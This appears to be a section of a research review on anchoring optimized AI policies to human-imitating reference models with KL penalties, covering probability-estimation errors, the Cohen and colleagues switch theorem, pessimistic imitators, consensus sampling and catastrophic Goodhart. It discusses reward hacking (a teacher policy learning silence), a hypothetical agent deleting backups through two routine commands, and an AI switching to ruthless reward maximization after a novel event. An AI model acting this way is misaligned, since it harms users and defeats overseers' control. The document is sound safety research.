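Since probabilities must sum to one, a model that underestimates some sequences must overestimate others. To find out which, LeBrun and colleagues damaged each of the 500,000 test sequences in 30 successive steps, by swapping, deleting, inserting or replacing a token (a word or word fragment) at random, which produced 15 million altered sequences. The medium GPT-2 estimated the probabilities about right after a few changes, but overestimated them after more. It also overestimated the probabilities of sequences made of random tokens. The learners had shifted probability from rare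 but valid sentences to nonsense.

Part of this result was inevitable. Over sequences from the true language, the average log ratio of model probability to true probability equals −KL(trusted‖reference), which is negative for every imperfect model, so some underestimation is guaranteed. The more informative findings are that the error grew with rarity, persisted with more data, and was accompanied by overestimation of nonsense sequences. LeBrun and colleagues also checked whether the error was larger for rarer sequences only because they were longer and accumulated more small errors. They found that the error grew faster with length than accumulation alone would predict.

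They acknowledged that their languages probably had less structure than human ones, but the learners had the same design as the model that defined the language, which should have made the task easier. Learners also did worse on languages whose next words were more predictable. The larger limitation is that a garbled sentence is unlikely to earn a high reward or harm anyone, and the experiment did not test whether models overestimate the probability of coherent but inhuman actions.

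### Larger models

The models in that study are tiny by current standards. Nobody can repeat the comparison exactly for later models trained on human text, because the true probabilities are unknown. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, used an indirect measure on four families of models with up to 72 billion parameters. They compared the average improbability a model assigned to its own text with the average it assigned to human text. The two averages would be equal for a model that matched human writing exactly.

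The models' own text became less predictable as it grew longer, while human text did not. Making the models larger helped very little with prose. In the newer families, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, the error on Wikipedia articles and stories fell roughly as model size to the power −0.13. If that trend continued, a tenfold reduction in error would take a model about 50 million times as large. For computer code the exponent was about −0.35, so the same reduction would take a model about 700 times as large.

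Cao and colleagues explain this with a simple model in which a generator goes off course whenever it produces a token that it saw only once in training. Prose has a longer tail of rare tokens than code, so adding more prose keeps introducing new tokens that appear only once. The theory predicts the measured trends fairly well, though they tested only three datasets. They measure the general spread of a model's text, which doesn't show how much probability the model puts on any particular bad action. Still, their results make it hard to argue that scale alone will soon remove the excess probability in the tails.

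Cohen and colleagues trained a policy to play a teacher, using the language model Mixtral as the reference. With a budget of 10 nats, the policy learned to answer a student with silence much of the time. Ten nats correspond to a probability of one in 22,000, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that teachers repeatedly say nothing in even that share of real conversations. They infer that Mixtral overestimates this behavior. Their inference is plausible, but they did not measure human conversations. They also give a theorem on why imitators assign some probability to simple inhuman behavior after unprecedented events.

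### Estimating the probability of rare outputs

Developers may not need to know the human probability. If they know that the reference model produces a disaster with probability 10^−9, a quantilizer with q = 0.001 produces it with probability at most 10^−6, whatever the human probability is. Estimating the model's probability by counting disasters in ordinary samples would take billions of runs, but other methods need fewer.

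The main method for estimating the probability of a rare event is importance sampling. Researchers build an altered model that produces the event often, sample from it, and weight each occurrence by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the altered one. If an event with an original probability of 10^−9 occurs in a tenth of the altered samples, the weights of those samples average 10^−8, and multiplying that average by one tenth recovers the original probability.

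Wu and Hilton tested this idea on language models with one to four layers. They estimated the probability that a random input would make a given token the model's top choice, for tokens where that probability was between 10^−9 and 10^−5. They obtained the true values from about 4 billion samples and allowed each method about 65,000 runs of the model. Importance sampling did best. A second method, which fits a distribution to the model's internal values and extrapolates into its tail, also beat ordinary sampling.

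More recent work estimates how often a model's own random sampling produces rare outputs. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) builds an altered version of the model by pushing the original's internal activations toward harmful replies. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), Yang, Mittal and colleagues change the model's weights instead, which lets them search for an event before they have seen an example of it. They tested more than 300 events, some with probabilities as low as 10^−9, on the smallest GPT-2 and on a Gemma model with 2.6 billion parameters. In the setting that was easiest to verify, their method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling for events with probabilities below 10^−7. On GPT-2, with 128 samples per estimate, 95% of the estimates for such events were typically within a factor of about 16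 of the true probability.

A 16-fold underestimate is tolerable for a quantilizer. If the true probability were 16 × 10^−9 instead of 10^−9, the quantilizer's upper limit on the event's probability at q = 0.001 would rise from 1 in a million to 16 in a million. Under a KL limit of 10 nats, the event could happen about half the time even if the estimate were exact.

Importance sampling can miss a path to the event if the altered model never produces it, and the estimate will then usually be too low. Yang and colleagues warn that the samples they observe can't guarantee that no path was missed. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, show that the best estimator depends on how much worse it is to underestimate a risk than to overestimate it. When they penalized underestimates heavily, an extrapolation method that tends to overestimate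 performed best. Someone checking an anchor against catastrophe should probably prefer a method that errs in that direction.

These estimates also depend on the situations in which the model acts. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) gave ten open-weight models prompts from the same distribution and estimated how often they would produce excessively long output. The estimates ranged from 0.4% to 100%, and they changed substantially when the prompts came from a different distribution. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) found that the highest probability of bad behavior on any one prompt grows predictably with the number of prompts, and used this to forecast risks at up to about a thousand times the tested volume. Such forecasts are useful for a model in ordinary use, but they don't account for how optimizing a policy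 changes its behavior on each prompt.

All of these methods require someone to specify the event first, which gives up part of the human anchor's original appeal.

### Cutting off unlikely tokens

A simpler reply is that developers can already remove a model's misplaced probability. Language models commonly generate text with truncated sampling, which sets the probability of unlikely tokens to zero at each step and rescales the rest. If developers truncated the reference model this way, no policy with a finite KL divergence from it could use the removed tokens.

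Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, prove that discarding low-probability tokens can remove every impossible token, meaning one that humans would never write in a given context. They assume that the model never underestimates a token's probability by more than a factor of e^δ. The possible tokens have a total true probability of one, so the model gives them at least e^−δ in total. That leaves at most 1 − e^−δ for any impossible token, so discarding every token at or below this threshold removes all the impossible ones.

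The assumption is demanding. If the model might give some token half its true probability, the threshold has to be 50%, and at most one token can pass it at each step. Hewitt and colleagues give 0.0003 as an example of a threshold in practice. For the guarantee to hold at that threshold, the model could never underestimate any token's true probability by more than 0.03%. Truncation also discards rare tokens that people do use, so it reduces overestimation by making underestimation worse. Finlayson and colleagues propose a more selective method that uses the structure of the model's output layer to prove that some low-probability tokens are genuine, but they tested it only in pilot experiments.

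Truncation improves generated text. Hewitt and colleagues show that in a simple model based on five-word sequences, one word from outside the data creates a context the model has never seen, and the rest of the text turns into nonsense. Truncation prevents this by removing the odd word.

A harmful plan can consist entirely of ordinary tokens. Suppose truncation stops the AI with the full disk from writing a command to delete the backups. It could still delete them with two routine commands, one that moves the backups into the folder for temporary files and one that clears the temporary files.

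These errors multiply over a sequence of actions. Suppose a plan has ten steps, and the model gives each one a probability of 20% when the human probability is 5%. Every step passes any reasonable threshold, and the model overestimates each by only a factor of four, but it overestimates the whole plan by a factor of 4^10, or about a million. The theorem by Finlayson and colleagues does not rule this out, because it guarantees only that each token's true probability is above zero.

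Applying the threshold to whole plans instead of single tokens does not work either, because almost any specific long sequence is improbable, including the ones people produce every day. In one of the artificial languages that LeBrun and colleagues used, the seven-word sentence "he was a complete east end player" has a probability of about 3 in a trillion. A threshold low enough to keep such sentences would also let through plans that people would almost never carry out.

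## Why an imitator permits inhuman behavior in unfamiliar situations

Many of these errors come from limited data or imperfect training, but Cohen and colleagues prove that one kind remains even in an ideal learner. They study a Bayesian imitator whose predictions combine every computable explanation of human behavior. When something happens for the first time, this imitator assigns a small probability to people abandoning their usual conduct and pursuing the proxy reward by any means. A policy anchored to the imitator can make that behavior certain, and its KL divergence from the imitator stays the same even if no human would ever act that way.

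### Imitation by weighing hypotheses

A Bayesian imitator starts with a set of hypotheses about the humans, each of which is a rule that gives the probability of every next action after any history. Each hypothesis has a prior weight, and the weights add up to one. Whenever a human acts, the imitator multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability that the hypothesis gave to that action, then rescales the weights to add up to one again. Its own prediction is the weighted average of the hypotheses' predictions. Suppose two hypotheses start with equal weight, and one gives a 90% chance that an administrator compresses old logs while the other gives 60%. After administrators do so ten times in a row, the first hypothesis has about 58 times the weight of the second.

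The theorem takes its prior weights from Solomonoff induction, a theory of prediction that Ray Solomonoff developed in the 1960s. The hypotheses are all the computer programs that can make such predictions, and a program n bits long gets a weight of 2^−n. Every extra bit halves the weight, so the theory formalizes Occam's razor. A task's Kolmogorov complexity, written K, is the length of the shortest program that does it.

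Elaborate behavior can be simple by this standard. A chess program that searches every line of play to the end would be short but would play perfectly. A program that searches for the actions with the highest total reward is also short, even if the resulting plan is intricate, because it computes the plan instead of storing it. The program might take longer than the age of the universe to run, but its weight depends only on its length.

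### A switch that no data can rule out

Let E be an event that has never happened, such as the server's clock reaching the year 2040. For any hypothesis about how administrators behave, we can write a companion hypothesis: they behave in exactly this way until 2040, and then do whatever earns the most proxy reward. A record that ends in 2039 can't count against the companion without counting equally against the original. Cohen and colleagues turn this observation into a proof:

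1. Take any hypothesis h. Its companion runs h until E happens and a reward-maximizing planner afterwards. The companion's program is at most Δ bits longer than that of h, and Δ is the same for every h.
2. Each extra bit halves the prior weight, so the companion's prior weight is at least 2^−Δ times that of h.
3. Until E happens, h and its companion give the same probability to every action. Each observed action multiplies both weights by the same number, so their ratio never changes, however long the record.
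4. The weights of all the hypotheses add up to one, so the weights of all their companions add up to at least 2^−Δ.
5. Once E happens, every companion predicts the planner's actions. The imitator therefore gives each possible sequence of later actions at least 2^−Δ times the probability that the planner gives it.
6. The probability ratio of planner to imitator is then at most 2^Δ for every sequence. Its base-2 logarithm is at most Δ, and so is the average of that logarithm.

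The conclusion is that

KL(planner‖imitator) ≤ Δ bits, where Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(target) + d.

Cohen and colleagues print the bound as Δ/log 2. If the logarithm is base 2, log 2 is 1 and the bound is Δ bits, which matches the proof. One bit is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, so this is about 0.69Δ nats. If the logarithm is natural, the printed bound is about 1.44Δ nats, which is still true but about twice as loose as it needs to be.

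K(U) is the length of a program that computes total reward, and this program only has to add up the rewards. K(E) is the length of a program that recognizes the event. The target is a number the planner uses to stop searching once it has found a policy whose expected reward exceeds a chosen level. That level can be arbitrarily close to the maximum, though a closer one may take a longer number to specify. The constant d covers the planner itself. Cohen and colleagues call d small because the planner needs only a search tree, Bayes' rule and a few conditional statements.

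The bound covers everything the AI does after E. Before E, the anchored policy can copy the imitator exactly without using any of its KL budget. If only dangerous strategies earn near-maximal reward, as Cohen and colleagues suppose, a budget of Δ bits permits one of them, even if the human record contains no dangerous behavior.

A cap on probability ratios doesn't solve the problem either. The proof limits the ratio for every sequence as well as the average logarithm, so the planner satisfies a cap of 2^Δ. A quantilizer that ranks whole policies and uses q = 2^−Δ would earn the most proxy reward possible under that cap, which is at least as much as the planner earns.

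Nobody has calculated Δ for a realistic system, and it could easily be hundreds or thousands of bits. A budget smaller than Δ still allows some chance of the switch. By the earlier formula for a single event, a budget of 10 nats lets the policy become the planner with a probability of at least 15% if Δ is 100 bits, and at least 1.5% if Δ is 1,000 bits. A tight limit on the lifetime total therefore reduces the danger, even in this theory.

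### Why more data helps so slowly

An event that has already happened can no longer serve as the trigger, so the simplest remaining trigger becomes more complex as data accumulate. This raises K(E) and therefore the budget the switch requires. But Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

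The proof uses the arrival of time step T as its event. This event is about as complex as the number T, and very large numbers can have very short descriptions. For example, to specify 2^k, we only need to specify k. Some power of two always lies between the length of the record and twice that length, so the AI has to wait at most as long again as the record has lasted. For a record of a trillion steps, k is about 40. For a trillion trillion steps, k is about 80, which takes only one or two more bits to write down. Squaring the amount of data therefore raises the complexity term by about one nat.

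The target can grow faster than this, because it depends on the probability of the entire history, which shrinks with every step. In the worst case, it grows by about one bit each time the history doubles in length. A history a thousand times longer would then add about 10 bits, or 7 nats.

The record of human behavior contains thousands of new events after which nobody became a ruthless maximizer. This evidence refutes the hypotheses that people switch to ruthless maximizing after every new event, or after one of those particular events, but it doesn't rule out the hypothesis that they switch after the current one. The imitator gives that hypothesis a tiny weight. A KL budget can still permit the behavior, because making an unlikely behavior certain uses only the logarithm of its inverse probability.

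Without optimization, the same hypotheses are nearly harmless. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, discuss an argument that an imitator might learn to achieve goals optimally, because "do this optimally" is often a simpler rule than "do this as a human would." They reply that an imitator has to model its whole dataset, and that a model that predicts human planning in most contexts but optimal planning in a few would be curiously cumbersome. They add that no human has ever planned optimally in the sense of taking over the world just to be sure of success. The companion hypotheses in the theorem are cumbersome in this way. If this makes them 30 bits longer, an imitator that samples its actions would act on them in about one in a billion such events, while an anchored policy with a budget of 21 nats could do so every time.

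### A teacher who learns to say nothing

The silent teacher mentioned earlier comes from an experiment in which Cohen and colleagues looked for a similar effect in a real model. Mixtral, an open-weight language model from 2023, was the reference model for the policy that played the teacher, and it also wrote the student's replies. A small sentiment classifier scored how positive each student reply was, from 0 to 1, and the policy received this score as its reward. The conversation ended at 256 tokens.

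They had trouble with the usual fixed penalty on KL divergence. Once the policy found a strategy with high enough reward, the penalty no longer mattered, and a penalty strong enough to stop this prevented the policy from learning anything. So they built a policy that can't exceed a fixed KL budget for the whole conversation. At each token, the network outputs the fraction of the remaining budget to use. They trained three policies with a budget of 20 nats and four with 10 nats, and set aside one of the 10-nat policies because it earned much less reward than the others.

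The policies exploited a flaw in the reward, which counts an empty student reply as neutral and scores it 0.5. If a pleasant exchange takes 30 tokens and scores 0.9, while a silent one takes 6 tokens and scores 0.5, the silent one earns almost three times as much per token. With a budget of 20 nats, the policy used much of it early to establish a pattern in which neither side said anything. It also switched from double to single line spacing, which left room for more replies. A budget of 10 nats was too small to change the spacing or guarantee silence, but the policy used nearly all of it to move toward silence, with moderate success.

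Cohen and colleagues then asked GPT-3.5 Turbo to compare pairs of transcripts. It judged the unmodified model's teacher better than the 10-nat teacher in 84.7% of comparisons and better than the 20-nat teacher in 88.7%, and it preferred the 10-nat teacher to the 20-nat one in 82.3%. When asked which transcript was more complex or unpredictable, it chose the unmodified model over the 10-nat teacher 71% of the time and over the 20-nat teacher 96% of the time. GPT-3.5 was a weak judge even in 2024, but it is easy to tell a conversation from a series of blank lines.

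### Total KL and KL per token

A policy can stay silent with little KL divergence from the reference model because language models continue patterns. As a made-up example, suppose the reference model gives an empty reply a probability of 1% at first, 10% after one empty reply, 50% after two, 90% after three and 99% from then on. Ten empty replies in a row would add 4.6 + 2.3 + 0.7 + 0.1 nats for the first four and almost nothing for the other six, or about 7.8 nats in all. If the probability stayed at 1%, the total would be 46 nats. In the theorem, too, the policy adds divergence once, when it switches to a new behavior, and the reference model then predicts that behavior by itself.

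This makes the average KL divergence per token a poor measure of how much behavior has changed. Cohen and colleagues trained the policies further on conversations of 512 tokens with the same total KL budgets, which halved the average per token. The teachers' share of empty replies still stayed about the same with 10 nats and rose with 20, because more of the conversation came after the switch. Ten nats over 256 tokens and 20 nats over 512 both average 0.039 nats per token, but the longer conversations with the larger total had more empty replies.

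A limit that seems strict per token can be very loose over a long task. At 0.01 nats per token, an agent would accumulate 693 nats (1,000 bits) in about 69,000 tokens, which is enough for a switch that requires 1,000 bits. Cohen and colleagues advise developers to think in terms of the total.

Developers can also lose track of the policy's total distance from the original model by replacing the reference model during training. *ARMOR* (2026) studies long training runs on mathematics and uses a KL penalty to keep the policy close to its own best checkpoint so far, because a penalty toward the original model quickly made performance worse. Like the penalties toward a recent snapshot described earlier, this one does not limit the total distance from the original model.

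### How much the theorem and experiment establish

The ideal imitator in the theorem is uncomputable, so it can't be built. Cohen and colleagues answer that Solomonoff induction formalizes extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, and that its failure should make us wary of systems that approach it. They also cite OpenAI cofounder Ilya Sutskever, who has argued that neural networks generalize well because they approximate a preference for short programs.

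The idealization matters most in step 5, where the imitator can predict the planner's actions only because it has unlimited computing power. A real language model can't give a brilliant plan as a whole a probability of 2^−Δ unless it can work the plan out. Otherwise the plan's probability is the product of the probabilities of its separate steps, which may be far smaller, and a policy would then need a much larger KL budget to follow the plan. Current reference models may therefore be safer than the theorem suggests whenever the policy plans much better than they do, but that protection would weaken as reference models improve.

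The experiment supports only part of the argument. It shows a policy using its budget to steer a reference model into simple behavior that earns more reward and makes the conversation worse. In the theorem, the dangerous behavior is simple because "maximize reward" is a short description. The silence in the experiment is simple for an unrelated reason, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not verify that part of the theorem's argument. The experiment also used only one model, one reward and a handful of training runs.

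A real teacher who has said nothing five times will probably say nothing a sixth time, so continued silence would add little KL even if the reference model predicted teachers perfectly. The low KL of those steps is therefore not evidence of an error by Mixtral. Only the low KL of starting the pattern suggests an error, and Cohen and colleagues did not check it against real conversations. The finding about total KL is more secure because it would hold even for a perfect reference model.

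Some LessWrong readers of the paper by Cohen and colleagues compared its result to adversarial examples, which are slightly altered images that fool image classifiers. One reader suggested applying the KL penalty at several scales, including to a summary of the text, because a summary of a silent lesson would look odd even if each blank line did not. The commenter noted that a penalty toward the true human distribution would do this automatically. A penalty on summaries would need its own reference model, which could have the same kind of errors.

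### The pessimistic imitator

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the reference model with one that never overestimates how likely humans are to take an action. The design comes from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). The pessimistic imitator ranks its hypotheses by current weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of all the hypotheses ranked at or above it. It then gives each action the lowest probability that any kept hypothesis gives it. When the kept hypotheses disagree, these probabilities add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks a human to choose.

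For the full disk, suppose two hypotheses remain:

| Action | Hypothesis A | Hypothesis B | Pessimistic imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compress old logs | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Move files to another disk | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| Delete the backups | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Ask a human to choose | | | 0.10 |

An ordinary Bayesian imitator that gave the two hypotheses equal weight would delete the backups once in 200 decisions. The pessimistic imitator never deletes them, so a policy with a finite KL divergence from it can't either.

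The guarantee has a short proof. Write T(a) for the true human probability of an action, M(a) for the pessimistic imitator's and P(a) for the anchored policy's. If the true hypothesis is among those kept, M(a) is a minimum over a set that includes T(a), so M(a) ≤ T(a) for every action. Then P(a)/M(a) ≥ P(a)/T(a), and the same holds for the logarithms. Averaging over what the policy does gives

KL(anchored‖pessimistic imitator) ≥ KL(anchored‖trusted).

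Any policy within the budget of the pessimistic imitator is therefore within the same budget of the humans. Ordinary imitation doesn't guarantee this, because KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality. The argument also works for whole sequences of actions and for a cap on probability ratios.

For this to work, the true hypothesis must stay in the kept set. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that it stays there forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is the true hypothesis's prior weight. If w is one in a million and α is one in a billion, the probability is at least 99.9%.

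After an unprecedented event, the true hypothesis keeps the probability of the planner's actions low. If α is small enough that the set also includes a companion hypothesis, the companion keeps the probability of ordinary actions low too, so the imitator has to ask for help almost every time. Cohen and colleagues summarize the change as moving from "don't do anything I wouldn't do" to "don't do anything I mightn't do."

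### What pessimism costs

Disagreement among the hypotheses uses up the KL budget. If the pessimistic imitator's probabilities add up to 0.9 at each decision, any policy that always acts without help has a divergence of at least −ln(0.9), or 0.105 nats, per decision. It would exhaust a budget of 10 nats after about 95 decisions, even if it did nothing unusual. Cohen and colleagues therefore let the policy decline to act. If the designers give zero reward when declining leaves a task unfinished, the policy has an incentive to act whenever its budget allows. Ideally, a human is available for the other cases.

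The requests become rarer with time. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that if we cube the probability of a request at each step and add up the cubes over all time, the expected total is finite. It is at most

A · α^−3 · (24/w + 12),

where A is the number of possible actions. The probability of a request therefore tends to zero, but the bound is enormous for any realistic choice of α and w.

The paper's toy example shows how loose the theorem's bound is. An assistant at a travel agency learns to choose restaurants for three fussy clients, who quit if there is strong evidence that someone is getting their preferences wrong. The imitator has about half a million hypotheses and sets α to 10^−14. Over 32,768 steps, it asked for help about 487 times on average, and no client quit in any of 20 runs. If all the hypotheses start with equal weight, the theorem would allow a total of about 2 × 10^50.

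Cohen, Hutter and Nanda also prove that events which are unlikely enough when the human acts stay unlikely when the imitator takes over. With the travel agency's numbers, this bound constrains an event only if its probability under the human is below one in 10^(10^19), so in practice it protects only against things the human would never do. The inequality for the anchored policy has no such constants, because it requires only that the true hypothesis be in the set.

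The largest assumption in the approach is that the imitator's collection contains a hypothesis that describes the humans exactly. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda accept that this is often infeasible. The designers must also set α well below the prior weight of this hypothesis, which they don't know. A smaller α is safer but keeps more hypotheses in the set, which leads to more disagreement and more requests. Training on many demonstrations before the imitator acts can help, because it usually concentrates the weight on fewer hypotheses.

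Pessimism also doesn't raise the limit that any human anchor puts on performance. One LessWrong commenter said the plan works until you want an AI to do something you couldn't do yourself. Another pointed out that people can reward a cure for malaria without recognizing each step toward it as something they might do. Cohen and colleagues still expect an anchored AI to be decently superhuman, which seems plausible for tasks where the main difficulty is choosing consistently among the things people might do. The method seems less likely to reach results that depend on steps no person would think of.

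### Ensembles and other approximations

No one has found a tractable way to build a pessimistic imitator for language. An obvious substitute is to train an ensemble of models and use the lowest probability that any of them gives to each action. The guarantee still holds if, for every action, at least one model doesn't overestimate the human probability. This condition is easier to meet than requiring one particular model to be right about every action. It fails if all the models share an error, which is likely when they learn from similar data by similar methods. In experiments with artificial languages, LeBrun's team found the same bias in models of several sizes and two designs. Cohen and colleagues call ensembles a possible step in the right direction, but they are reluctant to endorse one where a catastrophe is possible unless there is a strong argument that it covers all the relevant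 hypotheses.

The minimum also becomes very restrictive when it is applied at every token. If the models' disagreement leaves 10% of the probability unassigned at each token, the chance of writing 256 tokens without asking for help is about 2 in a trillion.

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes a related method that works on complete outputs. The user supplies several models and states how many, s, are safe, without having to know which. The method picks a model at random and draws an output from it. It accepts the output with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest probabilities that the models give it, divided by the average over all the models. If three models give an output probabilities of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.90, and s is 2, the method accepts it about 5% of the time. After R rejections, it abstains. With s = 1, the chance of drawing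 and accepting a given output on each attempt is the lowest probability that any model gives it, as in the pessimistic imitator.

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir prove that consensus sampling's chance of producing an unsafe output is at most R times the average chance for the s safest models, under any definition of unsafe. They tested the method on an image generator with three sources, one of which hid a credit card number in every picture. Picking a source at random would return such a picture a third of the time. Consensus sampling returned none over 30 prompts, and its abstention rate fell from 37% with one attempt to zero with four.

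The test favored the method, however, because the two honest sources were the same model and so agreed perfectly, and the dishonest one gave its own pictures a probability of one, which made them easy to reject. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir warn that the overlap between separately trained language models may shrink exponentially with the length of the output. If so, the method would nearly always abstain. They suggest using the method where answers are short or tightly specified, or designing models to overlap more.

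*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) argues that an adversary who controls the unsafe models can sharply weaken consensus sampling. It proposes a version that identifies and excludes unsafe models and never abstains. Never abstaining would make the method more useful as a product, but an anchor for a powerful optimizer needs to be able to abstain, because no output is well supported when the trustworthy models disagree about an unfamiliar situation.

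Other work aims to reduce the burden of requests for help. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) study an agent that can make irreversible mistakes and can apply what it learns in one situation to similar ones. They prove that the agent's total shortfall in reward and total number of requests can both grow more slowly than its running time, so the average of each per time step tends to zero. The result requires standard assumptions about the learning problem, but it doesn't require listing every possible hypothesis about the mentor.

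Pessimism can apply to the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its beliefs about humans. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that considers the most probable models of its environment and chooses the policy with the highest worst-case reward across those models. It defers to a mentor when the mentor seems likely to do much better. For any chosen class of events, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will, with high probability, never cause such an event unless one has happened before. Its performance eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, so the agent is less confined to human conduct than an anchored policy, but it is intractable.

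*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) proves that once a catastrophic event with a simple enough description has begun, the agent immediately hands control to a mentor, who can shut it down. No experiments have tested the design yet, and its safety guarantees require that the mentors never cause the event themselves. A mentor who takes over may also be unable to stop a successor that the agent has already built without the same restriction.

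## Why a KL penalty fails when reward errors are heavy-tailed

A reference model that matched human behavior exactly would remove the errors described so far, but a KL penalty could still fail because of errors in the reward. If those errors are heavy-tailed, some policies can get arbitrarily high proxy reward with arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference model, and their true utility need not improve at all. Kwa and colleagues proved this and named the outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. "Catastrophic" here means that optimization fails to improve true utility, though the average result may be no worse than the reference model's.

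### Heavy and light tails

Let F(t) be the probability that a random quantity exceeds t. The quantity is light-tailed if F(t) falls at least as fast as some exponential e^(−λt) with λ > 0. It is heavy-tailed if F(t) falls more slowly than every such exponential, so that e^(λt) · F(t) grows without limit for every λ > 0.

| Distribution | Tail | Chance of exceeding 10 | Chance of exceeding 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
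| Normal, standard deviation 1 | Light | 8 × 10^−24 | 10^−2174 |
| Exponential, F(t) = e^−t | Light | 5 × 10^−5 | 4 × 10^−44 |
| Stretched exponential, F(t) = e^(−√t) | Heavy | 0.04 | 5 × 10^−5 |
| Power law, F(t) = t^−3 for t ≥ 1 | Heavy | 10^−3 | 10^−6 |

Under the exponential, a value is 37% as likely to exceed 1,001 as to exceed 1,000. Under the power law it is 99.7% as likely, so a value that is already extreme could easily have been more extreme. When the sum of two independent heavy-tailed quantities is very large, it is usually because one of them is enormous.

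### How a tiny divergence buys unlimited reward

The central theorem concerns the distribution of rewards under the reference model. If this distribution is heavy-tailed and has a finite average, then for any target M and any positive ε, some other distribution has an average above M and a KL divergence from the first of less than ε. Kwa and colleagues prove it by constructing one:

1. Shift the rewards so that their average is zero, and choose the number of points c to add.
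2. Pick a threshold t larger than c. Multiply the probability of every reward above t by the same factor, so that together they have probability c/t. Scale down the rest to compensate.
3. The change moves a probability of almost c/t from rewards that average below zero to rewards above t. The average therefore rises by about c or more.
4. The KL divergence is at most about (c/t) · ln(1/F(t)). For a heavy tail, ln(1/F(t)) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence tends to zero as t increases.

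For example, rewards above a threshold t average 1.5t under the power law in the table, and t + 1 under the exponential.

| Tail | Change in probability | Added to average reward | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | Above 1,000: from 10^−9 to 1% | 15 | 0.15 |
| Power law | Above 100,000: from 10^−15 to 0.01% | 15 | 0.0024 |
| Exponential | Above 1,000: from 10^−434 to 1% | 10 | 9.9 |
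| Exponential | Above 100,000: from 10^−43,429 to 0.01% | 10 | 10.0 |

The divergence is roughly the new probability times the logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old. When the threshold rises a hundredfold, a hundredth of the probability adds the same reward. Under the power law, the logarithm rises only from 16 to 25, so the divergence falls by a factor of about 60. Under the exponential, the logarithm rises about a hundredfold, so the divergence stays about the same.

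The gain can be much larger than 15 points. Under the power law, raising the chance of a reward above a billion to 0.01% adds 150,000 points to the average reward, with a KL divergence of 0.0052 nats.

A second theorem shows that light tails prevent this. The earlier identity for the penalized objective implies that every policy P satisfies

average reward ≤ β · KL(P‖R) + β · ln Z

for any β at which Z, the reference model's average of exp(reward/β), is finite. A light tail guarantees that Z is finite when β is large enough, so a KL budget limits the average reward. As the budget shrinks to zero, the limit shrinks to the reference model's own average. With the exponential tail, adding 10 points costs at least 7.6 nats, and 0.0024 nats can add at most 0.07 points.

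### No penalty is strong enough

With a heavy-tailed reward, the objective "average reward minus β times KL divergence" has no finite maximum for any β. If β is 1,000, the penalty for the policy that adds 150,000 points is only 5.2. A larger β would raise that penalty, but a higher threshold would more than offset the increase.

The formula for the optimal policy also fails, because its rescaling factor Z is infinite for a heavy-tailed reward. Adjusting β during training to hold the divergence near a target doesn't help, because a policy that exploits reward errors can stay below any target.

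### From rewards to a language model

Kwa and colleagues construct a policy from a distribution of rewards by using two features of language models. The tokens a model writes fully determine the text, and the reward depends only on the finished text. They multiply the probability of every text with a reward above a threshold t by one factor, and the probability of every other text by another. Texts with the same reward keep their relative probabilities, so the KL divergence between the new and original distributions is the same whether it is measured over texts or over rewards. A policy can then produce the new distribution over texts by sampling each token according to its probability under that distribution, given the text so far.

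This argument doesn't carry over directly to an agent in a world with chance events. The agent controls only its actions, so it can't always make high-reward histories more likely without changing anything else.

A model with a limited context window can write only finitely many texts, so its rewards have a maximum and can't be strictly heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues treat a reward as effectively heavy-tailed if a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well and its largest values are large enough. For such a reward, "without limit" means "up to the largest reward any text can get."

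The policy that exceeds 100,000 points 0.01% of the time acts like the reference model in 9,999 of 10,000 replies, so the other reply would need enormous true utility to change the average much. The second theorem rules this out if true utility has a light upper tail. With an exponential tail, for example, a KL divergence of 0.0024 nats can raise average true utility by at most 0.07 points, while the policy's average proxy reward rises by 15. As the threshold increases, the largest possible gain in true utility tends to zero. This argument doesn't require the error to be independent of utility.

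The theorem limits only how much the policy can improve. If the worst outcomes are also heavy-tailed, the same tiny divergence allows average true utility to fall without limit. The policy would also be hard to recognize from a sample of its replies, since nearly all would look normal.

### Independent, light-tailed errors

Kwa and colleagues also prove a reassuring result. Let V be true utility and X the reward error, and suppose they are independent under the reference model. The optimal policy multiplies the probability of each outcome by

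exp((V + X)/β) = exp(V/β) · exp(X/β).

Because the expression splits into a factor for V and a factor for X, the two remain independent under the new policy. V then has the same distribution as if the designers had rewarded only true utility with the same β. Average true utility rises as β falls, and if utility has no upper limit, the average grows without limit.

Much of the divergence still goes into raising the error instead of true utility. Suppose true utility V and error X are normal, with standard deviations of 1 and 2. At β = 0.5, average true utility rises by 2 and average error by 8, with a KL divergence of 10 nats. With no error in the reward, the same divergence would have raised average true utility by about 4.5.

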